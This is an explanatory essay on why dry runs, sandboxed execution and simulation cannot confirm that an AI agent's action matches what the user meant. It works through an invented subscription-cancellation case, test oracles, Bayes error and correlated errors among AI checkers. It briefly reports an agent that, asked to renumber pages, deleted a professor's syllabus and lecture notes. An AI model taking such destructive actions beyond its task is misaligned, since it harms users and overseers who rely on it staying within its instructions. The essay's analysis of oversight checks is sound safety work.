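# Why dry runs and sandboxed execution cannot verify that an agent's action matches intent

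## What is a dry run, and what would it mean for an action to match intent?

A dry run reports what a change to a computer system would do without making the change. System administrators used dry runs long before AI agents existed, to catch bad commands before they reached a live server or database. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, now issue such commands too. Their tools can alter customer records, reconfigure servers, delete files or move money. A common safeguard is to do a dry run of the agent's action first and let the action go ahead if no problems appear. How much assurance this provides depends on how the dry run works and on what it means for an action to be the right one.

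### From an instruction to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers surround it with software that *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness: the tools the model may use, a memory, limits on what it may access, and a loop that keeps the agent running. The harness gives the model the user's instruction and a description of each tool. The model answers with a tool call, which is the name of a tool and the values to run it with. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or declares the task finished. An action is one such call, or a batch of them, that the agent proposes to execute.

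Take an invented case. A company sells subscriptions, and a manager tells an agent to "cancel the subscriptions of inactive customers". The agent looks through the company's database and finds no column called "inactive". It does find the date of each customer's last login, and it takes inactive to mean no login for 90 days. It then writes a command in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
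UPDATE subscriptions SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE last_login < now() - interval '90 days';
```

A condition on a date has now replaced the manager's word, and every later step, including the dry run, uses that condition.

### How rehearsals work

Some tools have a built-in planning mode. HashiCorp's Terraform manages servers and networks from text files in which engineers describe the infrastructure they want. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the files, and proposes changes that would make the objects match the files, without carrying them out. An engineer can save the plan and have Terraform execute it later. A script that runs the command can also request a detailed exit code, which indicates whether there were no changes, an error, or changes present, but not whether anyone wanted those changes.

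Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, has a dry-run mode that does more of the real work. To change a cluster, a person or program sends a request to a central server, and can mark that request as a dry run. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server then checks that the sender has permission to make the change, runs the plug-ins that can alter or reject a request, merges the change into the existing object, fills in default values and validates the result. It skips only the last stage, writing to storage, and returns either the object it would have stored or an error. The dry run is meant to be realistic, so under the feature's design document, *KEP-576* (2018), a dry run that tries to create an object that already exists fails with an "already exists" error, and one that tries to update a missing object fails with "not found".

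A dry run has to happen on the server to check the rules that only the server enforces. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that an older dry run missed all of these rules because it ran on the user's machine and never contacted the server. It adds that a preview is useful even when a request is valid, since defaults, plug-ins and merges can all produce an object the sender did not expect. A companion command, kubectl diff, therefore shows only the differences between the live object and the one the dry run produces.

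With a database, the agent can make the change and then undo it. It does this inside a transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. The client opens a transaction with BEGIN and ends it with COMMIT, which makes the changes permanent, or ROLLBACK, which undoes them. *Transactions*, a tutorial for the PostgreSQL database system, explains that other users can't see the changes while the transaction is open. To rehearse the cancellation, the agent opens a transaction, runs its command, reads the reply and rolls back.

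According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE*, a successful command returns the word UPDATE and the number of rows, which for the agent's command would be "UPDATE 412". The number includes rows that matched the condition but already held the new value, and a count of zero is not an error. To see which customers were included, someone has to add a RETURNING clause to the command, which makes the database list values from each row it updated.

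A container sandbox runs the agent's whole script for real, but in an isolated environment with its own file system, so the script deletes and overwrites only files that exist there. A reviewer can then inspect the results. Docker, for example, has a command that lists every file and directory added, deleted or changed since the container was created. This list works well for a script that tidies up a folder. It would be nearly useless for the subscription case, because a database keeps its tables in a few large files and the list would show only that those files had changed. The reviewer would have to query the database inside the container, and the results would depend on what data someone had put there, which may be a handful of made-up customers.

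Fork simulation removes that last uncertainty by starting from a private copy of the current live state. Before a user signs a transaction, a crypto wallet can execute it on a copy of the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, and show which balances would move. The method suits blockchains because they are deterministic, meaning that the same transaction on the same state gives the same result. Simulation is also more important there than in most systems, because nobody can reverse a transaction once the ledger has accepted it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, surveyed 317 works on blockchain agents and contrasts a transaction with an ordinary web request, such as one for the weather. A mistake in the request does little harm, while a mistake in the transaction can mean a permanent loss. Algithami therefore calls for validation and simulation before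 every execution. A company can do the same with its subscription database by running the update on a current copy and checking the result.

Teams also use replay, which means running a recorded action again, on the same state or a changed one, and comparing the results.

These methods differ in how much they execute. Terraform's planning mode works out a list of changes, a Kubernetes dry run processes the request up to the point of storage, and the other methods carry out the change where it does no harm or can be reversed. All of them have documented limits, but they are used to find out the same kind of thing, which *KEP-576* describes as whether the request would have succeeded and what would have happened.

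### Intent, effects and the places where they part

An effect is a change that an action makes in the world, such as an altered database row, a sent message or transferred money. A rehearsal produces predicted effects, and the preview is the report of them that a reviewer sees before the real run. In the invented case, the preview lists 412 cancellations and no errors. The actual effects happen at the commit, when the changes become permanent or leave the system.

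Intent is harder to define because it exists nowhere in the system. It consists of the outcomes and means that the user would accept, whether or not the instruction states them. The definition includes means because an agent could end the right subscriptions by deleting the customers' records, which the manager would not accept. It covers what the user "would accept" because people seldom think an instruction through. The manager may never have considered customers who pay a year in advance, but would still have a firm view on cancelling their subscriptions.

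An instruction usually has several readings, or interpretations consistent with its words. The agent took "inactive" to mean no login for 90 days, but the manager meant no payment for 90 days. Both are ordinary uses of the word, yet they cover very different groups of customers. There are 412 who have not logged in and 37 who have not paid, and only 30 are in both groups.

| | No payment for 90 days | Payment within 90 days |
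|---|---|---|
| **No login for 90 days** | 30 cancelled, as the manager wanted | 382 cancelled wrongly |
| **Login within 90 days** | 7 missed | left alone, as the manager wanted |

So 382 paying customers would lose their subscriptions, and 7 customers who should lose theirs would keep them. About 7% of the cancellations would be ones the manager wanted. None of this would produce an error, because the command is valid, the agent has permission to run it, and the database does what the command specifies.

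We need to distinguish the instruction, the intent behind it, the action, its predicted effects and its actual effects. Mismatches between them can arise in three places.

The agent has to choose an interpretation of the instruction before it acts, and it may choose the wrong one. It may also choose the right one but write a faulty command, for instance with 9 days instead of 90.

The live system may change between the dry run and the real run, so the command may not do what the dry run predicted. This change is called state drift. For example, a customer logs in an hour after the dry run, and the real command cancels 411 subscriptions instead of the number predicted.

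After a dry run predicts an action's effects, a person or program still has to decide whether they are acceptable, and that decision can be wrong even if the prediction is perfect. A reviewer who sees "412" but does not know how many customers the manager had in mind can only judge whether the number looks odd, and for a company with 50,000 subscribers it does not.

In the invented case, the mistake happens when the agent turns the instruction into a command, before the dry run starts. The dry run then accurately predicts what the mistaken command would do. At this stage, only whoever reviews the preview can catch the mistake, and the preview does not contain the manager's definition of "inactive".

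### Verification and validation

Engineers call this the difference between verification and validation. Verification determines whether a product meets its specification, an explicit and checkable statement of what it must do. Validation determines whether the product is what its users need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the best-known summary, from 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

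NASA makes the same distinction. *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in the approved requirements, and validation as showing that it serves its intended purpose in its intended environment, to the satisfaction of the customer and other stakeholders. A spacecraft part can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements left out something the mission needs.

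The two do not require different tests. Either can rest on a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration, and NASA's *Product Verification* even suggests combining them in a single test where that saves money. The difference lies in what the engineers hold the result up against. The same goes for a dry run. Held up against the agent's own condition, no login for 90 days, the 412 cancellations are correct to the last row. Held up against what the manager meant, they are wrong for 382 customers and leave out 7. A preview could therefore serve for validation, provided that someone brings the manager's standard to it. (Software testers call whatever decides whether a result is acceptable an oracle.)

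NASA's engineers verify spacecraft parts against requirements that people wrote down and approved before the test. An agent with a one-line instruction usually has no such document, and the only exact statement of the task is the command it has just written. Verifying the effects against that command only checks the agent's work against its own reading of the instruction. Fu and colleagues write that one advantage of having agents act through code is that the harness can execute the code and so "verify what the model intended", which may differ from what the user intended. They later count programs, tests, logs and configuration files as code but exclude human intent, although they note that software may try to estimate it.

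Tool makers leave people to check whether an action matches intent. HashiCorp tells engineers to review the final plan before applying it, to make sure it "still matches your intent". The PostgreSQL tutorial gives an example of such a check. A clerk takes 100 dollars from Alice's account and credits Bob's, then realises the money should have gone to Wally, rolls back the credit and credits Wally instead. The credit to Bob was a valid command and raised no error; the clerk caught the mistake by knowing who the money was for.

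## Why can a clean run not show what the user meant?

Suppose either of two managers, Ruth or Omar, could have typed "cancel the subscriptions of inactive customers". Ruth means customers who have not logged in for 90 days, and Omar means those who have not paid in that time. The database is the same whichever of them typed it, and the agent proposes the same login-based command as before.

The dry run then also gives the same result, with 412 cancellations and no errors. All 412 are right if Ruth typed the instruction, but 382 are wrong if Omar did.

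A script, a set of rules or another AI model could check the action after the dry run and approve or reject it. If the check uses only the instruction, the state of the database, the proposed action and the effects, it has no basis for correctly approving the action for Ruth and rejecting it for Omar, because all four are identical for both users. A more realistic sandbox or a longer preview would not help, because the extra detail would also be identical.

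Even very small programming tasks have this problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a language model to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user wants to keep a single copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another wants to remove every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes a function that keeps one copy. The function runs without errors for both users, but its result is wrong for the second.

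### The lowest possible error rate

A check like this will still be right some of the time, and we can work out how often. Suppose 100 managers give the instruction, with the same database and the same proposed command. Eighty of them mean logins and 20 mean payments. The check has no information that distinguishes the two groups.

| Verdict | 80 managers who mean logins | 20 managers who mean payments | Wrong verdicts |
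|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | right | wrong | 20 |
| **Reject** | wrong | right | 80 |

Always approving is the more accurate policy, and it is wrong 20% of the time. Mixing the two verdicts at random does not improve on it. Let p be the probability that the effects fit what the manager meant, and let q be the probability that the check approves. Its error rate is then

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

The check's error rate is a weighted average of 1 − p and p, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. With p = 0.8, the minimum is 20%. A check that flipped a fair coin would be wrong half the time.

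Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) defines it for any yes-or-no prediction as the average of min(P(0|X), P(1|X)), where X is whatever the predictor can observe and 0 and 1 are the possible answers. Because this is an average, it can be low even when the error rate on unclear instructions is high. If nine instructions in ten have only one plausible reading and the tenth splits 80 to 20, the best possible check misjudges about 2% of all actions but about 20% of the ambiguous ones.

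When an instruction has more than two readings, a check that only approves or rejects can use the total probability of the readings that the effects satisfy as p. Identifying the right reading is harder. *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) gives the lowest possible error in choosing among several options as 1 minus the probability of the most likely one, so with three equally likely readings, even the best guess is wrong two times in three.

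A dry run adds the command's effects to the information the check can use. But the command and the database determine those effects, and both are the same for all 100 managers, so the effects cannot distinguish managers who mean logins from those who mean payments. The minimum stays at 20% even with a perfect sandbox, and only information that differs between Ruth and Omar can lower it.

The minimum counts mistakes but ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose a wrong approval does harm C and a wrong rejection does harm c. With p = 0.8, approving does 0.2C of harm on average and rejecting does 0.8c, so approving is less harmful only if C is less than four times c. Cancelling 382 paying customers surely does more than four times as much harm as making a manager wait, so the company should hold the action back even though most managers would have been happy with it. *Protecting the System,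 Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) similarly argues that the confidence a system requires before acting should depend mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action.

### Why complete testing would not help

This problem differs from a better-known limit of software testing. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Engineers can test only a negligible share of them, so whole classes of critical cases may go untested. But for any pair of numbers they do test, they can find out what the product should be.

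In the cancellation, by contrast, the agent will run one command on one database, so a dry run on an exact copy of that database covers the only input that matters. Dijkstra's limit does not apply, because, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input can prove a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. But complete coverage does not protect Omar's 382 customers, because the check still has no correct answer to compare the result with.

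Writing more tests does not show what the user meant unless someone who knows that writes them. Tests written by the agent would be based on its own reading of "inactive", so the command would pass them even if the user meant something else.

### Only the user can confirm intent

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) work with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. They treat a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would be happy with, so a program is correct if it belongs to that set. No software can test this directly, because the set exists only in the user's mind, and a user who can't program can't inspect the code either.

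A developer can write a specification from the user's instruction and test the program against it. But people leave things out of instructions, so the specification will usually allow programs the user would reject. "Create a file at /some/path" does not mention the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. A program has to fill in these details, and it can get them wrong and still satisfy the specification. Councilman and colleagues conclude that only the user can determine whether a program fits the intent, and they present this as a property of the problem rather than of their system's design. Lahiri likewise finds that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

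Bhatia and Neuman go further and doubt that anyone can confirm intent definitively, even after the event. They distinguish whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. A system can predict that a purchase will stay within budget and later confirm that it did. It has no comparable way to confirm what the user wanted, since nobody can observe another person's state of mind, and what users say afterwards depends partly on how things turned out. Their feedback, including whether they let an action stand, measures what they tolerate. Omar, for example, might let a mistaken cancellation stand because the customer was unprofitable, or because he never noticed it.

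For this reason Bhatia and Neuman object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026 for purchases by agents. The standard uses cryptography to bind a purchase to limits a person authorised, such as the amount, merchant and time window. It also carries the person's open-ended instructions, but with no claim that it enforces them. Bhatia and Neuman accept that the engineering is sound, but worry that the name suggests someone has solved the harder problem.

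This scepticism about the user's own word seems too strong if intent means what the user would accept. Omar could read a clear description of the action before the commit and say that it isn't what he wants. He might misread it or change his mind later, but his answer is much better evidence of his intent than anything in the dry run.

### Context and inference

Instructions usually come with context that helps show what the user meant. If the company's handbook defines an inactive customer as one who has not paid for 90 days, almost every manager who uses the word will mean that. Perhaps 1 in 100 will mean logins, in which case a check that rejects the agent's command will be wrong only 1% of the time. The formula allows for this, but the improvement comes from the handbook. The dry run still shows 412 cancellations and no errors, and a check could have rejected the command by comparing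 its text with the handbook before anyone ran it.

A reading can also look certain without being what a particular user meant. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for an Ansible program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". Ansible runs on a controlling machine and sends commands to remote ones, so the request could mean copying the file from the controller to the remote machine, from the remote machine to the controller, or within the remote machine. The researchers meant the last of these. All six models wrote only code that copied from the controller, possibly because Ansible's copy module does that by default. One deliberately ambiguous example cannot show how often models misread instructions, and the models may have chosen what most Ansible users would want. Still, nobody could have told from the models' agreement that the researchers wanted something else.

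A model can also try to infer what the user meant. Omar's past emails might show that he always discusses customers in terms of payments. That would distinguish him from Ruth, so the model could approve the command for her and reject it for him. This is often worth doing, but the verdict on intent then depends on the model's inference, which may be wrong however good the dry run is.

*ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must simulate any transaction that would change the blockchain before signing it. Fixed rules screen the simulated result for disallowed actions. A language model then reviews it again, considering the address's history, market conditions and whether the intent is consistent with the state of the blockchain. The simulation supplies facts about the transaction, but the language model makes the judgements that go beyond fixed rules.

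Such judgements are also hard to evaluate. To test whether a model's reports of 80% confidence that an action matches the intent are accurate, its developers have to compare many of them with what users wanted. Bhatia and Neuman point out that developers usually have only acceptance rates and later feedback, and these have the weakness described above. The 20% minimum assumes that the check uses the right value of p. A check with a badly wrong estimate could reject when it should approve, and do worse.

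### Users who have not made up their minds

People often mean nothing definite by a word like "inactive", though the case of Ruth and Omar assumes that each of them does. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for Transaction Simulation to Enhance Crypto Wallet Security* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, regards a user's intention as so complex that even the user can't easily access it. On this view, it makes little sense to fault a dry run for not revealing an intent that does not yet exist.

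Automatic approval is harder to defend when the user hasn't yet decided what they want. Suppose Omar doesn't know exactly which cancellations he wants until he reads the preview's list, finds a customer who has paid a year in advance, and decides that such customers should stay. The preview helped him form a view, but he had to read it and decide. Ruth might read the same list and let the cancellations go ahead. A script approving the action for Omar would have done so before he had a view for the action to match.

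Users also change their minds during a task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model plays a user whose goals change while an agent is working. The changes lowered the agents' partial-credit scores in one interactive test, but the gap disappeared when the simulated user stated the complete final goals near the end of the conversation. The simulated users' goals were more distinct and clearly defined than most people's, but the agents still needed the user to tell them what had changed.

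### What simulation adds

Advocates of simulation say that it narrows the gap between what users want and what systems do. Buterin defines the purpose of security as minimizing that gap. According to ForkLog, he proposes that users state what they want, then look at a simulation of the consequences and press "OK" or "Cancel". Persson (2024) likewise argues in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, a talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, that a preview lets people make an informed decision instead of fully trusting the application that prepared the transaction.

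They are right wherever the user did not know what the action would do. Suppose a website offers a free token, but the transaction it asks the user to sign would hand over everything in the wallet. The user can't tell this from the raw transaction, but a simulation shows the balance falling to zero. Hardly anyone would accept that, so p is close to 0 and rejecting the transaction is almost never a mistake. The same applies to the incident in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, in which the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. A request to renumber pages can't be read as a request to delete them, and the professor would have caught the mistake at a glance from a list of the files about to be deleted.

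This is compatible with the 20% minimum. A dry run adds no new information in principle, because its effects can be worked out from the command and the database, but no reviewer can work out 412 cancellations by reading a line of SQL. Reviewers without a dry run will therefore make more mistakes than the minimum, and a good preview can bring their error rate down towards it. To get below the minimum, they need to know more about the user.

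EtherWorld's *Vitalik's New Take on Security & Human Intent* illustrates the difference with a user who wants to send Bob 1 ETH, a unit of Ethereum's currency. The system identifies Bob only by an address, which is a string of characters. If the user typed an extra zero, a simulation would show a transfer of 10 ETH. If the user copied the wrong address, it would show 1 ETH going to that address, which looks like a correct payment to anyone who doesn't know Bob's. Buterin proposes having users express what they want in several overlapping ways and going ahead only if these agree. His safeguards include simulation, spending limits and approval by more than one key. He would also use a language model as a filter, but EtherWorld reports that he would never make it the only judge of what the user wants. Algithami, who calls for simulation before every blockchain transaction, also proposes a separate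 standard format for stating a transaction's goal unambiguously.

### The limits of the argument

The two-manager argument applies even to programs simple enough to analyse completely. The cancellation is a single command whose behaviour a database engineer can work out in full, but a clean run still cannot show what the user meant. Bhatia and Neuman discuss a review by Shi and colleagues that makes a different argument, which may be correct. It draws on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about what programs can determine about other programs, to argue that no method can verify, across all inputs, whether an agent's behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

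It is still possible to check part of what a user wants. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), Dijkstra responded to programmers who thought correctness proofs were impractical because nobody knows exactly what a program has to do. He wrote that they were confusing "exact" with "complete", since some broad requirements can be exact while others are still missing. Ruth and Omar may disagree about who is inactive but agree that the agent must not delete customer records. A script can check that rule after a dry run, and the result will be correct for both of them.

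Some ambiguities are harmless because one action suits every reading. Councilman and colleagues asked models for a program to download a code repository with a tool called git. Some programs installed git first, and others assumed it was already there. Installing git first suits nearly everyone, because users without git need it and users who have it will usually not mind. An agent can sometimes choose an action that is harmless under every reading. In the subscription case, it could cancel only the 30 customers who have neither logged in nor paid. This would leave the job unfinished for both managers but would not cancel anyone either manager wanted to keep.

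The argument also includes no estimate of p for real instructions, since the figure of 0.8 is invented. For a request such as "delete the file report.pdf", p may be so close to 1 that the difference is negligible.

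## What does software testing offer when the right answer is unknown?

Software testers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Running a program gives them its output, but to find a mistake they also need an oracle, which is a way to judge whether that output is correct. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. Over the past fifty years, testers have found several ways to catch mistakes without knowing the right answer, and most of them also work on an agent's dry run.

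### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 definition quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, he wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output. This could be a table, a hand calculation, a simulated result or an informal description of the requirements. It must be external because a program's output can't be the standard for judging itself. For the same reason, the 412 cancellations in the agent's preview can't be used to judge whether they are correct.

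Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) considered programs for which nobody has a usable oracle. One example calculates a company's total assets. An expert would know that $300 was wrong, but couldn't tell whether $1,134,906.43 was correct or should have been $1,135,627.85. The expert has only a partial oracle, which can rule out some answers but can't identify the right one. Likewise, a person reviewing the subscription preview would stop a command that cancelled 49,000 subscriptions, but 412 and 37 would both look reasonable.

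Weyuker described three classes of these programs. Some are written to find an answer nobody yet knows, and others produce too much output to check. In the third class, the tester has misunderstood the task and compares the output with a specification different from the original.

That misunderstanding most closely matches Omar's case, where a script based on the agent's reading would check for logins instead of payments. A tester with the wrong specification gets a clear pass or fail and has no reason to doubt it, whereas testers who know they lack an oracle will at least treat a result with caution.

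In 2015, Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications and gave the problem exact definitions. They describe a test as a sequence of things done to a system and responses observed from it. An oracle D is a partial function from these sequences to true or false, which means that it accepts some, rejects others and may give no verdict on the rest. They also define a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer for every test. Except in the most trivial cases, nobody can know G, but it allows us to define two ways in which a real oracle can be good. For a test a, D is sound if

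D(a) ⇒ G(a)

so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if

G(a) ⇒ D(a)

so that it accepts everything that is correct.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An oracle that approves everything is complete, because it never rejects a correct result, and one that rejects everything is sound. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl write in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) that testers usually design their oracles to be complete but that sound ones are rare in practice. An oracle often checks only some of a program's outputs or stored data, so it misses faults elsewhere. For example, a script that checks only the subscriptions table would not detect it if the agent's command also emailed every customer. An oracle can also be incomplete, for instance if it expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 when that is accurate enough for the program's users.

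The ground truth for an agent's action is whether the user would accept it, so it differs between Ruth and Omar. Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical argument that a human oracle could be both sound and complete if correctness is a subjective human assessment. That view of correctness suits intent quite well, though it would be strange to apply it to arithmetic.

### Where testers get their oracles

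Barr and colleagues sort the research by where the standard for correct behaviour comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which compare a program's behaviour with a formal specification. In the subscription case, a specified oracle might enforce the rule "cancel nobody who has paid in the last 90 days". This would protect all 382 of Omar's paying customers, but whoever wrote the rule would already have to know that payments were the right criterion.

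Derived oracles check a program's behavior against other material, such as documentation, past runs or an earlier version of the program. A regression test, for example, treats the earlier version as correct and looks for differences. If a clerk did the same job last quarter and cancelled 35 subscriptions, a script could compare the two runs and raise an alarm at 412 cancellations. The clerk's run is evidence about intent because it comes from outside the dry run. But the comparison also carries over any mistake the clerk made, and Ruth may have given the job to an agent because she wanted it done differently.

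Developers can also derive rules automatically. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times and proposes rules that held on every run. Some of these rules may have held only by coincidence, so a person then decides which are genuine. Barr and colleagues report a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had proposed.

Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the particular program. They look for behavior that is almost always wrong, such as crashing or no longer responding, which Barr and colleagues call "blatant faults". There are exceptions, such as a tool built to find crashes, which is supposed to cause them.

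"Ran without error" is an implicit oracle. It rejects a command that misspells a column name, lacks permission or breaks one of the database's rules, and it accepts everything else. It is close to complete, since users seldom want a command that fails, but it is far from sound, because it accepts the login-based command for both Ruth and Omar.

A database query that runs successfully gives only weak evidence that it is correct. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) studied SQL queries that AI models had written from questions in ordinary language, and counted a query as correct if it returned the same result as one written by a person. Richardson scored several warning signs by how often they ranked a correct query above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether the query ran at all and whether repeated attempts agreed each scored between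 about 0.61 and 0.68. The combined verdicts of AI judges from two providers scored 0.82. Calculating any of these scores required the human-written queries, and an agent working for Omar has no such query to compare with.

When there is no automatic oracle, a person has to judge the output. Much of the research on human oracles is about reducing this work by giving people fewer, shorter tests with realistic data, which is easier to understand. Some researchers have paid crowds of online workers to judge outputs, and found that the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A worker with the company's handbook could check the cancellations against its definition of "inactive", but a worker without it would have to guess what Omar meant, as the agent did.

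### Comparing independent versions

A pseudo-oracle is a second version of a program, written independently by another team or in another language. The tester runs both versions on the same input. If the outputs differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Engineers have also used this idea in live systems through N-version programming, where several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output.

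The company could give the manager's instruction to a second agent and do a dry run of both commands. If the second agent chose payments, the two lists would contain 412 and 37 customers, and someone could look into the difference before any subscription ended. The comparison should cover the customers as well as the totals, since two lists of the same length can contain different customers.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because it is strong evidence only if the two versions tend to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Individually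 the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input substantially more often than if their failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote the programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

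Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is larger than necessary, because a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter contains all three points. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle that gave different answers in very close cases.

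Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The improvement came mainly from outvoting a few very bad programs, since more than half of the programs had no failures.

In the angle failures, programmers who read an ambiguous sentence differently from its author produced working code that gave the wrong answer. Language models also make the same mistakes as each other when the task is clear. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. If one program fails 4 out of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would be expected to share 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures by chance. On average, 65.9% of program pairs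 shared significantly more failures than chance predicted. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

Multiple-choice questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

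It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. A statistical model that allowed for correlated errors had predicted 2.3%.

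We can calculate how much shared errors weaken a second opinion. Suppose two AI models check claims, and they wrongly accept false ones at rates p₁ and p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, they would both accept about 2.2%, more than four times as many. If the better model shared all its errors with the other, the figure would be 5% and the second opinion would catch none of them.

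A common remedy is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models with a method that reads a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another version of the method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual accuracy had more effect than their family.

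Even completely independent agents would not solve Omar's problem. Suppose two such agents each choose the login reading 80% of the time. They will both choose it 64% of the time. Among 100 managers whose agents agree on logins, 20 still mean payments, because neither agent could tell which managers those were. Agreement makes it less likely that one of the agents typed 9 days instead of 90, but it does not lower the 20% minimum. The six models that all misread the researchers' request to copy a file also agreed with one another.

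Disagreement is more useful here. The two agents will choose different readings 32% of the time, and when they do, that is a good reason to ask the manager before going ahead.

### Checking relations between runs

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, needs only one program. The tester runs it twice with different inputs and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates eˣ. Few people know the value of e to the power 0.3, but multiplying it by e to the power −0.3 must give 1. If the two outputs don't multiply to 1, the program has a fault.

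A program meant to compute e^x can pass the check that e^x × e^−x = 1 and still be wrong. If the programmer used 2 or any other positive number in place of e, the product would still be 1.

Relations need not involve arithmetic. Testers have used them on search engines, where nobody can say exactly which pages a search should return. A search for pages containing either of two terms should return at least as many results as a search for one of them, and if it returns fewer, something is wrong.

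For the subscription command, a tester can change the length of the window. Anyone who has been inactive for 90 days has also been inactive for 60, so shortening the window from 90 days to 60 must not remove anyone from the list. Dry runs are ideal for this, because the agent can run both versions without cancelling anything. The results might look like this:

| Condition in the command | 90 days | 60 days | Relation holds? |
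|---|---|---|---|
| **No login in the window** | 412 | 530 | yes |
| **No payment in the window** | 37 | 58 | yes |
| **A login in the window (sign reversed)** | 49,588 | 49,470 | no |

If the agent had typed ">" instead of "<", it would have selected the active customers, and the list would have shrunk. The relation catches this serious mistake without the tester needing to know how many customers are inactive. But the relation holds for both logins and payments, so it can't help decide between Ruth's meaning and Omar's. It also wouldn't catch a command with 9 days in place of 90, because the tester replaces that number in both runs.

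Another relation is that the customers selected by a condition and those selected by its opposite should add up to all 50,000. If 25 customers had never logged in and so had no login date in the database, the two groups together would be 25 short. In SQL, a comparison with a missing date is neither true nor false, so these customers would appear in neither group. Ruth may well think of someone who has never logged in as inactive, so she would see from the shortfall that the command has a gap. She would still have to decide what to do about these customers.

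Suppose the tester tries to separate the two readings with a relation by copying the database, adding a payment today for one of the 412 customers, and repeating the dry run. Under Omar's meaning, that customer should drop off the list. The agent's command ignores payments, so the customer stays on it and the test fails. That failure would save Omar's customers. Under Ruth's meaning, however, the customer should stay, so the same test would reject a correct command. To choose this relation, the tester must already know that payments should affect the list, which the agent didn't know.

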